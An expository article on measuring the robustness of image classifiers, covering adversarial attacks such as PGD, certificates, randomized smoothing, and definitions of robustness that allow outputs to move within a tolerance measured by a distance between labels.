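# Robustness of classifiers measured by distance between outputs

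## What robustness to small input changes usually means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example photographs of road signs into types of sign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. The input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses. The network computes one score per class from x, and a function called softmax usually turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can treat them as probabilities. The prediction, f(x), is the class with the highest score, and it does not show how far that score was above the others.

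Robustness concerns how f(x) changes when x changes slightly. Networks with excellent test results are often not robust. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples, which are images that differ imperceptibly from correctly classified ones but get the wrong label. In a well-known example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph "panda" and then, after a change too faint to notice, "gibbon". Each pixel value changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

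### Budgets and norms

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the biggest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. Both norms are used to approximate whether two images look the same to a person, though Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such norm measures human perception perfectly.

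Tiny changes to an input can change a classifier's answer because their effects add up. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten everyday classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For one image, the total is 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, changes every number by that amount, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights (assuming none of them hits 0 or 1). Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, so the classifier no longer answers "cat". The same change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

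If the attacker had chosen the directions by coin toss, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by less than 0.02. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved more generally, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, that linear classifiers tolerate random noise better than adversarial noise by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A model that does well on noisy pictures may therefore still fail under a deliberate attack.

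### Exact agreement and robust accuracy

The usual definition of robustness at an input x asks for exact agreement:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x′ is the altered input and f(x) is the clean prediction, the model's output on the unaltered input. The definition is more than a decade old and still standard. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a program that checks the robustness of a network's outputs, and a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. That specification is the formula above with the ℓ2 norm, which requires the top-scoring class to be the same for every input within ε.

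The formula compares the model's outputs with each other and does not use the true label, so a classifier that gives every input the same label passes perfectly, as Fawzi and colleagues point out, even though it is useless. The main figure usually reported is therefore robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally one would count the inputs for which no x′ within the budget produces a wrong label, but nobody can search the whole region around an image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because someone may find a better attack.

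A network with high ordinary accuracy can have no robust accuracy. One standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Defended models are much more robust but less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models, published up to 2024, with ordinary models. At the same budget, the most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary model scores 99.5% on clean images, nearly six points higher. The 98 defended models in that category average 53.44% robust accuracy.

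### How an attack searches

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one class that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. The input's true class is called the seed class. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every class and keeping the result closest to the original input. They report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target, because some targets are harder to reach than others.

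Most attacks of either kind follow gradients. Training adjusts a network's constants to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. An attacker leaves the constants alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field, takes many small ones. For an ℓ∞ budget it goes like this:

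1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Work out, for each input value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then try again from other random starting points.

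One round of PGD is x′ ← Π(x′ + a · sign(∇L(x′, y))), where L is the loss, y the seed class, a the step size and Π the projection. A targeted attack replaces y with the target class and the plus with a minus, so that the image moves towards the target. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

To test how well PGD searches for the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network trains on the perturbed images that PGD produces against it and so learns to keep its worst-case loss low. Their CIFAR-10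 network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

### Surviving an attack and holding a certificate

An image that withstands PGD may still be vulnerable to another attack. For example, defensive distillation, a retraining method that looked promising in 2016, cut the success rate of the known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

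A certificate is a proof that no permitted x′ changes the predicted class. Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Most certifiers that run on networks of useful size are conservative. They never certify an input that fails the definition, but they may return no certificate for one that satisfies it.

Tobler and colleagues' method is conservative in this sense and simple enough to check by hand. For each pair of classes i and j, the program computes in advance a number L(i, j), an upper limit on how fast the gap between their scores can change as the input changes. If the top class leads another class by more than ε times that limit, no permitted change can close the gap. Suppose the lead is 2.0, the limit is 5 and ε is 0.3. The lead can then shrink by at most 1.5, so the top class stays ahead. When the top class passes this test against every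 other class, the program certifies the output.

On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the program certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. The share that withstood a set of attacks was 1.72 percentage points higher, so the true share of robust images for this network lies between 95.74% and 97.46%. Results were worse on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. The network classified 57.7% of those images correctly, and 35.95% were both classified correctly and certified at a budget of 0.141.

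Proving properties of a certifier's code is useful even when the mathematics already has a proof, because an earlier certifier had bugs even though its mathematics looked sound. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary, undefended digit classifier and rescaled its weights, leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. At a budget of 1.58, the earlier program reported 98.42% of test images as correct and certified. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust.

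### Randomized smoothing

Limits like L(i, j) tend to be very loose for large networks. Randomized smoothing sidesteps the problem by never looking inside the network. It replaces f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns whichever class f outputs most often when someone adds random noise to the image:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is Gaussian, independent for each input value, and σ sets its strength. Earlier work had already derived guarantees for this construction, but loose ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee possible from the class probabilities alone. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

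R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.64. If the network is surer under noise, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it rises to 1.16.

The argument is simplest with two classes. Moving the image a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The only known fact about f is that it assigns a share p_A of the original cloud to the winning class. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its winning share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). Any real network with the same p_A therefore keeps at least this share, which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The formula gives the same limit when p_B = 1 − p_A.

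Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence limit on its probability. If that limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. In their experiments, the resulting certificate holds with at least 99.9% probability. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified 49% of test images as correct at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

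*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still presents the certificate as the basic formulation. Recent work mostly tries to improve its results, and the main obstacle is the choice of σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report a newer ImageNet classifier that, with σ fixed at 0.5, certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2.0. With σ fixed at 1.0, it certifies 47.8% at radius 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2.0. They proved that σ may vary from image to image, provided it stays constant within the certified region, and their system certifies 60.6% and 17.0% at the same two radii. They too define robustness as f(x′) = f(x).

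### Where exact agreement falls short

All of these methods treat a changed label as a failure, whatever the new label is. Misreading a "school crossing" sign as "cycles crossing" counts the same as misreading a 20 limit as 70, although both crossing signs tell a driver to slow down and watch for people, and *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) puts the speed-limit error in the worst of its three grades of danger. An untargeted attack succeeds when it reaches any wrong class. In the smoothing formula, p_B is the probability of the runner-up class, even if confusing it with the top class would be harmless, so an image can lose its certificate because the model's predictions are split between two signs that call for the same driving. A model with higher robust accuracy could still be more dangerous if the few errors it makes are serious ones.

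A definition that requires exact agreement does not work for numerical outputs. If a network takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle, the angle varies continuously with the image, and even an invisible change in brightness will usually change it slightly. Requiring exact agreement around every possible image would force the network to output the same angle for all of them, since a chain of small steps connects any image to any other. Smoothing would also have to be redesigned, because angles that all differ slightly have no majority. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) mention in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, that a "tolerant" version of the property is more practical for continuous outputs, but they assume no tolerance because their subject is classification.

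## Robustness as a limit on how far the output may move

The wider definition of robustness keeps the perturbation budget ε but lets the output change by a limited amount. An output distance d takes two predictions and gives a number for how far apart they are, and a tolerance δ is the largest distance that still counts as robust. A model f is then robust at an input x if

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

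Suppose a classifier reads speed-limit signs of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph, d is the difference in mph, and δ is 10. If the clean prediction for an image is 30, the classifier is robust at that image as long as it outputs 20, 30 or 40 for every permitted x′. It is not robust there if it outputs 50 for even one permitted x′.

Exact agreement is a special case. If d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, and 0 ≤ δ < 1, the output stays within the tolerance only if the label stays the same. At δ = 1 every classifier satisfies the formula, because no two labels are more than 1 apart. The speed-limit classifier likewise satisfies it automatically once δ reaches 50. A claim of robustness in this sense therefore means little unless δ is given.

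For numerical outputs, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies the formula with the ε-δ condition for continuity at a point (calculus textbooks usually swap the two letters). Continuity requires only that for each δ some ε works, even one too small to be useful, whereas robustness fixes both numbers in advance.

### Where the distance enters an attack

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe robustness from the attacker's side. Given x, the attacker looks for an input x′ that meets three constraints:

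1. Admissibility: x′ belongs to a set of allowed inputs, such as images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1.
2. Distance: x′ is no further from x than a number α, by some chosen measure.
3. Target behaviour: replacing x with x′ changes the model's behaviour by at least a number β.

If such an x′ exists, the model fails at x. The output distance belongs in the target-behaviour constraint. One of their formulas for this constraint is L(f(x), f(x′)) ≥ β, where L measures the discrepancy between two outputs. If we replace L with d, set α to ε, and require the discrepancy to be greater than δ, an attacker can succeed exactly when the model is not (ε, δ)-robust at x.

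Dreossi and colleagues fit about twenty published methods into this scheme, many of which differ in their target-behaviour constraint. The constraint is f(x′) = t for a targeted attack with target class t, and f(x′) ≠ f(x) for an untargeted one. For several verification methods, the constraint is that f(x′) must fall outside a set of acceptable outputs that depends on f(x). One such set contains all labels within a tolerance δ of the clean prediction.

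Suppose the clean prediction is 20 mph. If the outputs must agree exactly, the attacker succeeds with any of the five other limits. With δ = 10 the attacker needs a prediction of 40 or more, and with δ = 40 the attacker needs 70, which makes the attack targeted. Dreossi and colleagues note that untargeted adversarial examples are easier to find than targeted ones and harder to defend against. Raising δ should therefore make the defender's job easier, but it weakens the guarantee.

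The scheme also turns a yes-or-no question into two measurements. The first is the smallest change to the image that causes a given harm, such as shifting the reading by more than 10 mph. The second is the largest shift an attacker can cause within a given budget for changing the image.

Meng and colleagues call the idea "tolerant misclassification" and "tolerant misprediction", which they credit to a 2018 paper by Seshia, Dreossi, Ghosh and others. They mean it to cover both continuous outputs and groups of labels, such as the five classes that a network ranks highest.

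### Similar definitions that limit something else

Several other definitions allow the output to change a little. In the table, s(x) is the list of scores the classifier uses to pick its label, and each condition must hold for every x′ within ε of x.

| Name | Condition | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | f(x′) = f(x) | The scores, as long as the same class stays on top |
| Output distance on labels | d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ | The label, within the tolerance |
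| Bound on scores | ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ δ | The label, if the top scores are close |
| Lipschitz bound | ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ | The same, but very small input changes may move the scores only very slightly |
| Relaxed top-K | For some k up to K, the k highest-scoring classes stay the same | The order within that group |

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that no class's score should change by more than a fixed amount. This is the (ε, δ) definition with the list of scores as the output and the largest change in any one score as d. They preferred it to requiring the same label because it also makes sense near a boundary between two labels, where a small change in the input should be able to change the label. They tested one network from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system at five inputs, allowing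 input changes of up to 0.018. Three of the inputs were robust at a tolerance of 0.01, four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03. The slowest proof took more than ten hours on a single machine.

A bound on how far the scores may move does not determine whether the label changes. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, illustrate this with a blurry handwritten digit that a network considers 51% likely to be a 7. If a perturbation lowers that to 49%, the scores hardly move but the label changes to 9. If it raises the figure to 91%, the scores move a long way but the label stays the same. Requiring exact agreement between labels rules out only the change to 9, while a tight bound on scores rules out only the rise to 91%. Casadio and colleagues think the bound on scores gives the right result in both cases.

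Whether a small change in the scores matters depends on what uses the output. A planner that receives the whole list of probabilities can treat 51% and 49% as nearly the same. If a car receives only the winning label, the same small change could switch that label from 20 to 70 mph. When each score can move by at most δ, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the top score leads by more than 2δ, because the top score can fall by δ while the runner-up rises by δ.

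Casadio and colleagues' experiments show how large the difference can be. They trained small networks on pictures of clothes and on ten classes of German traffic signs, then ran a verification program on 200 test images from each set, with a budget of 0.1. For the most stable traffic-sign network, the program proved that the scores stayed within the tolerance for 97% of images, but that the correct class kept the highest score for only 4.5%. On clothes, the figures were 100% and 34%. Mistakes on clean images explain little of this, because larger networks trained the same way were about 93% and 87% accurate. The tolerance was loose, at 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and a tighter one would have protected more labels.

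Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, raise a similar objection to the tolerant definition as a whole. They argue that the numerical values of a classifier's outputs are uninteresting, because outputs with slightly different values can represent different classes, and that classification therefore needs exact agreement. This is a good objection to bounds on scores and to subtracting arbitrarily assigned class numbers, but it does not apply to a distance between the labels themselves, such as the difference between two speed limits.

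A Lipschitz bound limits the output's movement to L times the size of the input change. This is stronger than a fixed tolerance δ, because if the bound holds for all input changes within the budget ε, the output moves by at most εL, and the model is robust with δ = εL. But a model can stay within a fixed tolerance without satisfying any Lipschitz bound, since its output may jump suddenly by as much as δ. Labels also jump at a decision boundary. Two almost identical images on either side of it get labels a fixed distance apart, so no Lipschitz bound can hold for labels there, however large L is.

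Lipschitz bounds are hard to prove for a finished network. In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, the program could not prove the property for any of the images, and they concluded that such programs could not yet handle it. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) defines Lipschitz robustness for a network that controls a gliding drone, but the robustness property it checks around each training point is the weaker one with a fixed limit. Designers can avoid this problem by building a network with a known Lipschitz bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of such designs, uses the bound to prove exact agreement, as Tobler and colleagues' certifier does.

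Casadio and colleagues consider the Lipschitz property the most desirable of the four they compare, but also the hardest to interpret. They ask what it would mean for the distance between two outputs to be at most twice the distance between two images. A fixed limit on the change in output, such as 10 mph, is easier to interpret because it doesn't require converting between pixels and speeds.

**Top-k agreement.** Researchers often count a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's k highest-scoring classes. Robustness can be defined similarly, by requiring this group of k classes to stay the same. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that this requirement is not weaker than requiring the top class to stay the same. Suppose three classes score 9, 5 and 4.8, and a permitted change can move each score by at most 1. No class can overtake the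 first, but the other two can swap places, so the top class is stable while the top two are not. If there is a fourth class with a much lower score, the top three are also stable.

Relaxed top-K robustness requires a stable group of top classes, of some size between 1 and K. Exact agreement is the case K = 1, and a larger K can only make the requirement easier to meet. It was tested on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, where an image may show a highway crossing farmland but has only one official label. At a budget of 0.141, a network trained for exact agreement was both correct and certified on 74.9% of images. A network trained for groups of up to three reached 90.8%, counting an image as correct if the true class was in the certified group. The first network could not certify 39% of the highway images, and the second certified 72% of those.

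Part of the gain comes from the easier test. The more important difference from an output distance is that the network's own scores decide which labels belong together, so a network could in principle receive a certificate for the pair "20 mph or 70 mph". On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of related things, Leino and Fredrikson found that 78% of the certified groups fell within one of the 20, while the rest mixed classes from different groups.

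If such a certificate shows that the group of top classes stays the same, the class predicted at x′ must belong to that group. So if every label in the group is also within δ of the clean prediction, the model is (ε, δ)-robust at x.

### Measuring from the clean prediction or from the true label

The (ε, δ) definition measures how far the output moves from the clean prediction f(x), which may be wrong. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, instead measure from the true label y. They average the distance from y to each possible label, weighted by the network's probabilities, and require this average to stay below a threshold for every permitted x′. For a 20 mph sign, if the network gives 90% probability to 20 and 10% to 70, the average distance is 5 mph.

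The two reference points are closely related if d satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. (It is one of the axioms of a metric, and some natural tables of harms break it.) Going from f(x′) to y by way of f(x) gives

d(f(x′), y) ≤ d(f(x′), f(x)) + d(f(x), y)

The error under attack is therefore at most the error on the clean input plus the distance the attacker moves the output. If the model is (ε, δ)-robust at x, that distance is at most δ. Suppose the speed limit on a sign is 30 mph, the model predicts 40 mph on the clean image, and δ is 10 mph. The attacker can then push the prediction to at most 50 mph, an error of 20 mph. The bound is often pessimistic, because a perturbation may also move the output towards the truth.

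Conversely, if every output for perturbations within the budget is within δ of the true label, two of those outputs can differ by as much as 2δ, but no more. For a 30 mph sign, a clean prediction of 20 and a perturbed prediction of 40 are each 10 mph from the true label but 20 mph from each other. With a tolerance of 10 mph, the model passes if its outputs are compared with the true label but fails if they are compared with the clean prediction.

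Both approaches assume that the true label stays the same when the image changes. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2017) criticise earlier definitions for leaving this assumption unstated. They add an oracle, meaning whatever determines the true label, and count x′ as adversarial only if the oracle gives x and x′ the same label. For malicious PDF files, the oracle can be a virtual machine that opens the file and monitors what it does. If the true label changes from y to y′, a third term, d(y, y′), is added to the right-hand side of the inequality.

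Certificates have a practical reason to start from the clean prediction, since nobody knows the true label of an image that a deployed system has just taken. Leino and Fredrikson make this objection to an earlier certificate for top-k predictions, which was evaluated by checking whether the true class stayed in the top k. On a test set, the true labels are known, and the error measured from them is usually closer to what people care about. Measuring from the true label also avoids a problem with the clean-prediction version, which may record a failure when a perturbation corrects a wrong prediction.

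### Should robustness depend on accuracy?

In *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) postulate that robustness is a different property from accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label must always count as maximally robust. They also postulate that robustness must not depend on the tool used to measure it, so the success rate of a particular attack is only an estimate of it. Robust accuracy, as usually reported, mixes robustness and accuracy and also depends on the attack.

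The main argument against definitions that mix robustness with accuracy is that they cause disputes that are really about words. Some researchers found that robustness and accuracy conflict, while others found a conflict only when the perturbed inputs no longer resemble natural data. Tibo and colleagues trace such disagreements mostly to different definitions of robustness. Casadio and colleagues add a reason from training, where the loss often has one weighted term for accuracy and another for robustness. If the robustness term compares outputs with the true label, it penalises stable but wrong predictions, and the weights no longer control the two goals separately.

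High robustness alone may be worthless, as the constant classifier shows, but accuracy and robustness can be measured separately and then combined. The triangle inequality does this for distances. Tibo and colleagues prove a counterpart for plain accuracy under random perturbations. If a model is 95% accurate, and a perturbation changes the true class 1% of the time and the model's prediction 4% of the time, then accuracy on the perturbed data is at least 90%.

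### From one input to all inputs

All the definitions so far concern a single input x, and this is called local robustness. Global robustness makes the same demand of every pair of inputs in some region:

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ for all x and x′ in the region with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Global robustness is attractive because a local result covers only one neighbourhood and leaves the model's behaviour elsewhere unknown, as *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) explains. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several competing definitions of the term and calls for more work on a precise one.

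With exact agreement, global robustness is impossible for any useful classifier on a connected region, meaning one in which a continuous path joins any two points. The set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is connected, since any image can fade gradually into any other. The proof walks along such a path:

1. Take any two images a and b and draw the straight line between them.
2. Cut the line into n equal steps, with n large enough that each step is no longer than ε.
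3. Neighbouring points on the line are within ε of each other, so exact agreement gives them the same label.
4. Follow the steps from a to b. The label never changes, so f(a) = f(b).

Since a and b were arbitrary, the classifier gives every image the same label. Digital images have discrete brightness levels, but the argument still works if ε allows a step of one level.

Izza and Marques-Silva prove the same result and illustrate it with a classifier that takes a single number as input. The classifier was trained on five examples and switches class at about 0.6946. At the training example 0.7, the prediction is stable only for changes smaller than about 0.0054, and at the switching point it is not stable for any budget. Their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are futile goes too far, because the proof only rules out one fixed ε for all inputs. A certificate for the input 0.7 with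 a budget of 0.005 is still true. Methods such as randomized smoothing calculate a separate radius for each input, and that radius may shrink to zero at a boundary.

Measuring the distance between outputs changes the conclusion of the proof. In step 3, neighbouring points now get labels at most δ apart. The walk from a to b therefore gives a chain of labels from f(a) to f(b) in which consecutive labels are at most δ apart. The classifier may use many labels, provided that such a chain links any two of them.

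Speed limits meet this condition easily. With δ = 10, a classifier can use all six limits and be globally robust, as long as its reading passes through 30, 40, 50 and 60 on the way from 20 to 70. The proof also shows that an image read as 20 and an image read as 70 must be more than 4ε apart. The readings differ by 50 mph, and each step of length ε changes the reading by at most 10 mph, so the walk needs at least five steps. Four intermediate bands, each ε wide, are enough to separate the two sets of images.

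If the classifier must also recognise stop signs, small steps no longer connect all its labels. Suppose d puts "stop" at a distance of 100 from every speed limit. Somewhere between a photograph of a stop sign and one of a 30 sign, the label has to jump by 100, so the classifier can't meet any tolerance below 100. A definition that covers all inputs includes the images at the jump, even though they may be meaningless blends that no camera would record.

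One solution is to require robustness only in a chosen region of the input space, as Katz and colleagues do in their definition of global robustness. If real stop signs and real speed-limit signs form separate clusters more than ε apart, no chain of short steps within the region connects them. Such clusters are hard to describe because nobody has a formula for the set of realistic images. Casadio and colleagues suggest approximating this set with small balls around the training examples. They consider it desirable to limit how far the output moves across all realistic inputs, but to require exact agreement only away from decision boundaries.

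Another solution adds a label, ⊥, for "cannot certify". *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that return ⊥ in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes. This fits the distance version if ⊥ is at distance 1 from every class, different classes are at distance 2 from each other, and δ is 1. A short step may then lead from a class to ⊥ but never directly to another class. Such networks often return ⊥. On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, Leino and Fredrikson report a rejection rate of 63.9% for one at a budget of 0.141.

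Low confidence can serve the same purpose as ⊥. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies the requirement only to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, so the label may change where confidence is low. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that this can still be too strict, because it forbids a confident prediction from changing to any other label within ε, even one predicted with low confidence. The newer version requires agreement only when both predictions are confident. Neither version distinguishes harmless label changes from dangerous ones.

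Global properties are also much harder to verify than local ones. Katz and colleagues explain that a local check fixes x and searches a small neighbourhood, while a global check involves two copies of the network, with both inputs free to vary. In 2017 their program could verify local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes and global robustness for networks of a few dozen. The 2026 method extends verification of the confidence-based version from networks of 15 neurons to networks of 500, and to inputs of up to 561 numbers, less than a fifth of the numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

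## When a table of harms counts as a distance

The (ε, δ) definition accepts any rule that turns two outputs into a number. Testing one permitted change only requires comparing d(f(x), f(x′)) with δ. Other arguments about robustness require adding distances. For example, the bound on a model's error under attack adds the distance from the true label to the clean prediction and the distance from the clean prediction to the attacked one. The argument about global robustness adds the distances along a chain of small steps from image to image. Adding distances gives a valid bound when they are differences between speed limits, but it can fail badly when they come from a table of harms, which people usually fill in one confusion at a time.

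### What the axioms mean for labels

A metric is a function d that obeys four rules, or axioms, for all outputs a, b and c. Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues (2013), in *Good Recognition is Non-Metric*, list them as follows:

1. Non-negativity: d(a, b) ≥ 0.
2. Identity: d(a, b) = 0 exactly when a = b.
3. Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
4. Triangle inequality: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Non-negativity means that no wrong label is better than the right one. It follows from the other three conditions, since 0 = d(a, a) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, a) = 2d(a, b).

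The identity rule requires that d(a, b) = 0 exactly when a = b. If d(a, a) were above zero, a model could fail the test without changing its output. If two different labels could be at distance 0, a distance of 0 would not prove that the label stayed the same, so robustness with δ = 0 would be weaker than exact agreement.

Symmetry means that reading a as b is exactly as harmful as reading b as a. Without symmetry, a local test still works if everyone agrees which label comes first. A global test compares every pair of nearby inputs in both orders, so the larger of the two harms must stay within δ.

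The triangle inequality means that confusing label A with label C is never more harmful than confusing A with B and B with C combined. It ensures that n steps of at most δ each move the output by at most nδ in total, which a limit on each step would not guarantee by itself.

### Different labels at distance zero

A pseudometric obeys all these rules except that different outputs may be at distance 0. For example, *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* gives the lowest severity level, 0, to mistaking a "pedestrian crossing" sign for "school crossing". In *Center Smoothing*, a method for certifying models whose outputs are sets or images, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) use a total variation distance that is 0 between a picture and a copy in which every pixel is brighter by the same amount. Their proofs allow different outputs to be at distance 0.

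In a pseudometric, two labels a and b at distance 0 are equally far from every other label c, because the triangle inequality gives d(a, c) ≤ 0 + d(b, c) and the same holds with a and b swapped. Labels at distance 0 from each other therefore form groups of interchangeable labels, and treating each group as a single label gives an ordinary metric.

A zero in a cost matrix can mean much less than a zero distance. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a zero for a confusion that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause. Two classes with such a zero between them can still differ greatly in how dangerous it is to confuse each of them with a third.

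### Relaxing the triangle inequality

Some useful costs fail the triangle inequality by a limited factor. They satisfy the relaxed version

d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c))

for some constant γ ≥ 1, with γ = 1 giving the ordinary rule. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits the idea to a 1998 paper by Fagin and Stockmeyer.

Suppose someone thinks that large speed errors are disproportionately dangerous and measures harm by the squared difference in mph. Reading 20 as 40 then has a harm of 400, which is twice the combined harm of reading 20 as 30 and 30 as 40 (100 + 100). Kumar and Goldstein note that γ = 2 is always enough for squared straight-line distance.

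The factor γ compounds over a chain. If each of four steps has a distance of at most δ, the relaxed inequality limits each half of the chain to 2γδ and the whole chain to 4γ²δ, compared with 4δ for a true metric. Squared speed differences can reach this limit: four steps of 10 mph have a squared difference of 100 each, while the full 40 mph has one of 1,600. *Simultaneously Approximating All ℓp-norms in Correlation Clustering* (2023) reports a similar effect in an algorithm for grouping data, whose guarantee loosens by a factor of 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. This factor is 5 for a true metric and about 12 for the distance in that work, where γ is only 10/7.

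Every symmetric table with no zeros between different labels satisfies the relaxed inequality for some γ. Going from one label to another through a third adds two entries, and their sum is at least twice the smallest entry, so a γ of half the ratio of the largest entry to the smallest is always enough. If the table does have zeros between different labels, then whenever the entries for a–b and b–c are both 0, the right-hand side is 0 for any γ, so the entry for a–c must be 0 too.

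Some proofs, including those in *Offline Inverse RL* about whether a learner can succeed at all, need only a finite γ. A safety guarantee also needs a small γ. If δ is 1 on a scale that ends at 10, a bound of 20 on two steps is useless because no value on the scale exceeds 10.

### Harm depends on direction

Medical diagnosis is the standard example of asymmetric harm. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, explain that missing a malignant growth is potentially more harmful than a false alarm, which also leads to needless procedures, anxiety and wasted resources. In their experiment on skin images, Xin and colleagues treat a missed malignancy as 10 times as harmful as a false alarm.

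Kumar and Goldstein suggest making an asymmetric distance symmetric by taking the larger of the two directions, or their sum. For the skin example this gives 10 or 11 both ways, so a false alarm counts as much as a missed cancer, and the difference the doctors wanted to express is lost. Any symmetric distance between only two classes has this problem, because the total is the number of errors times a constant.

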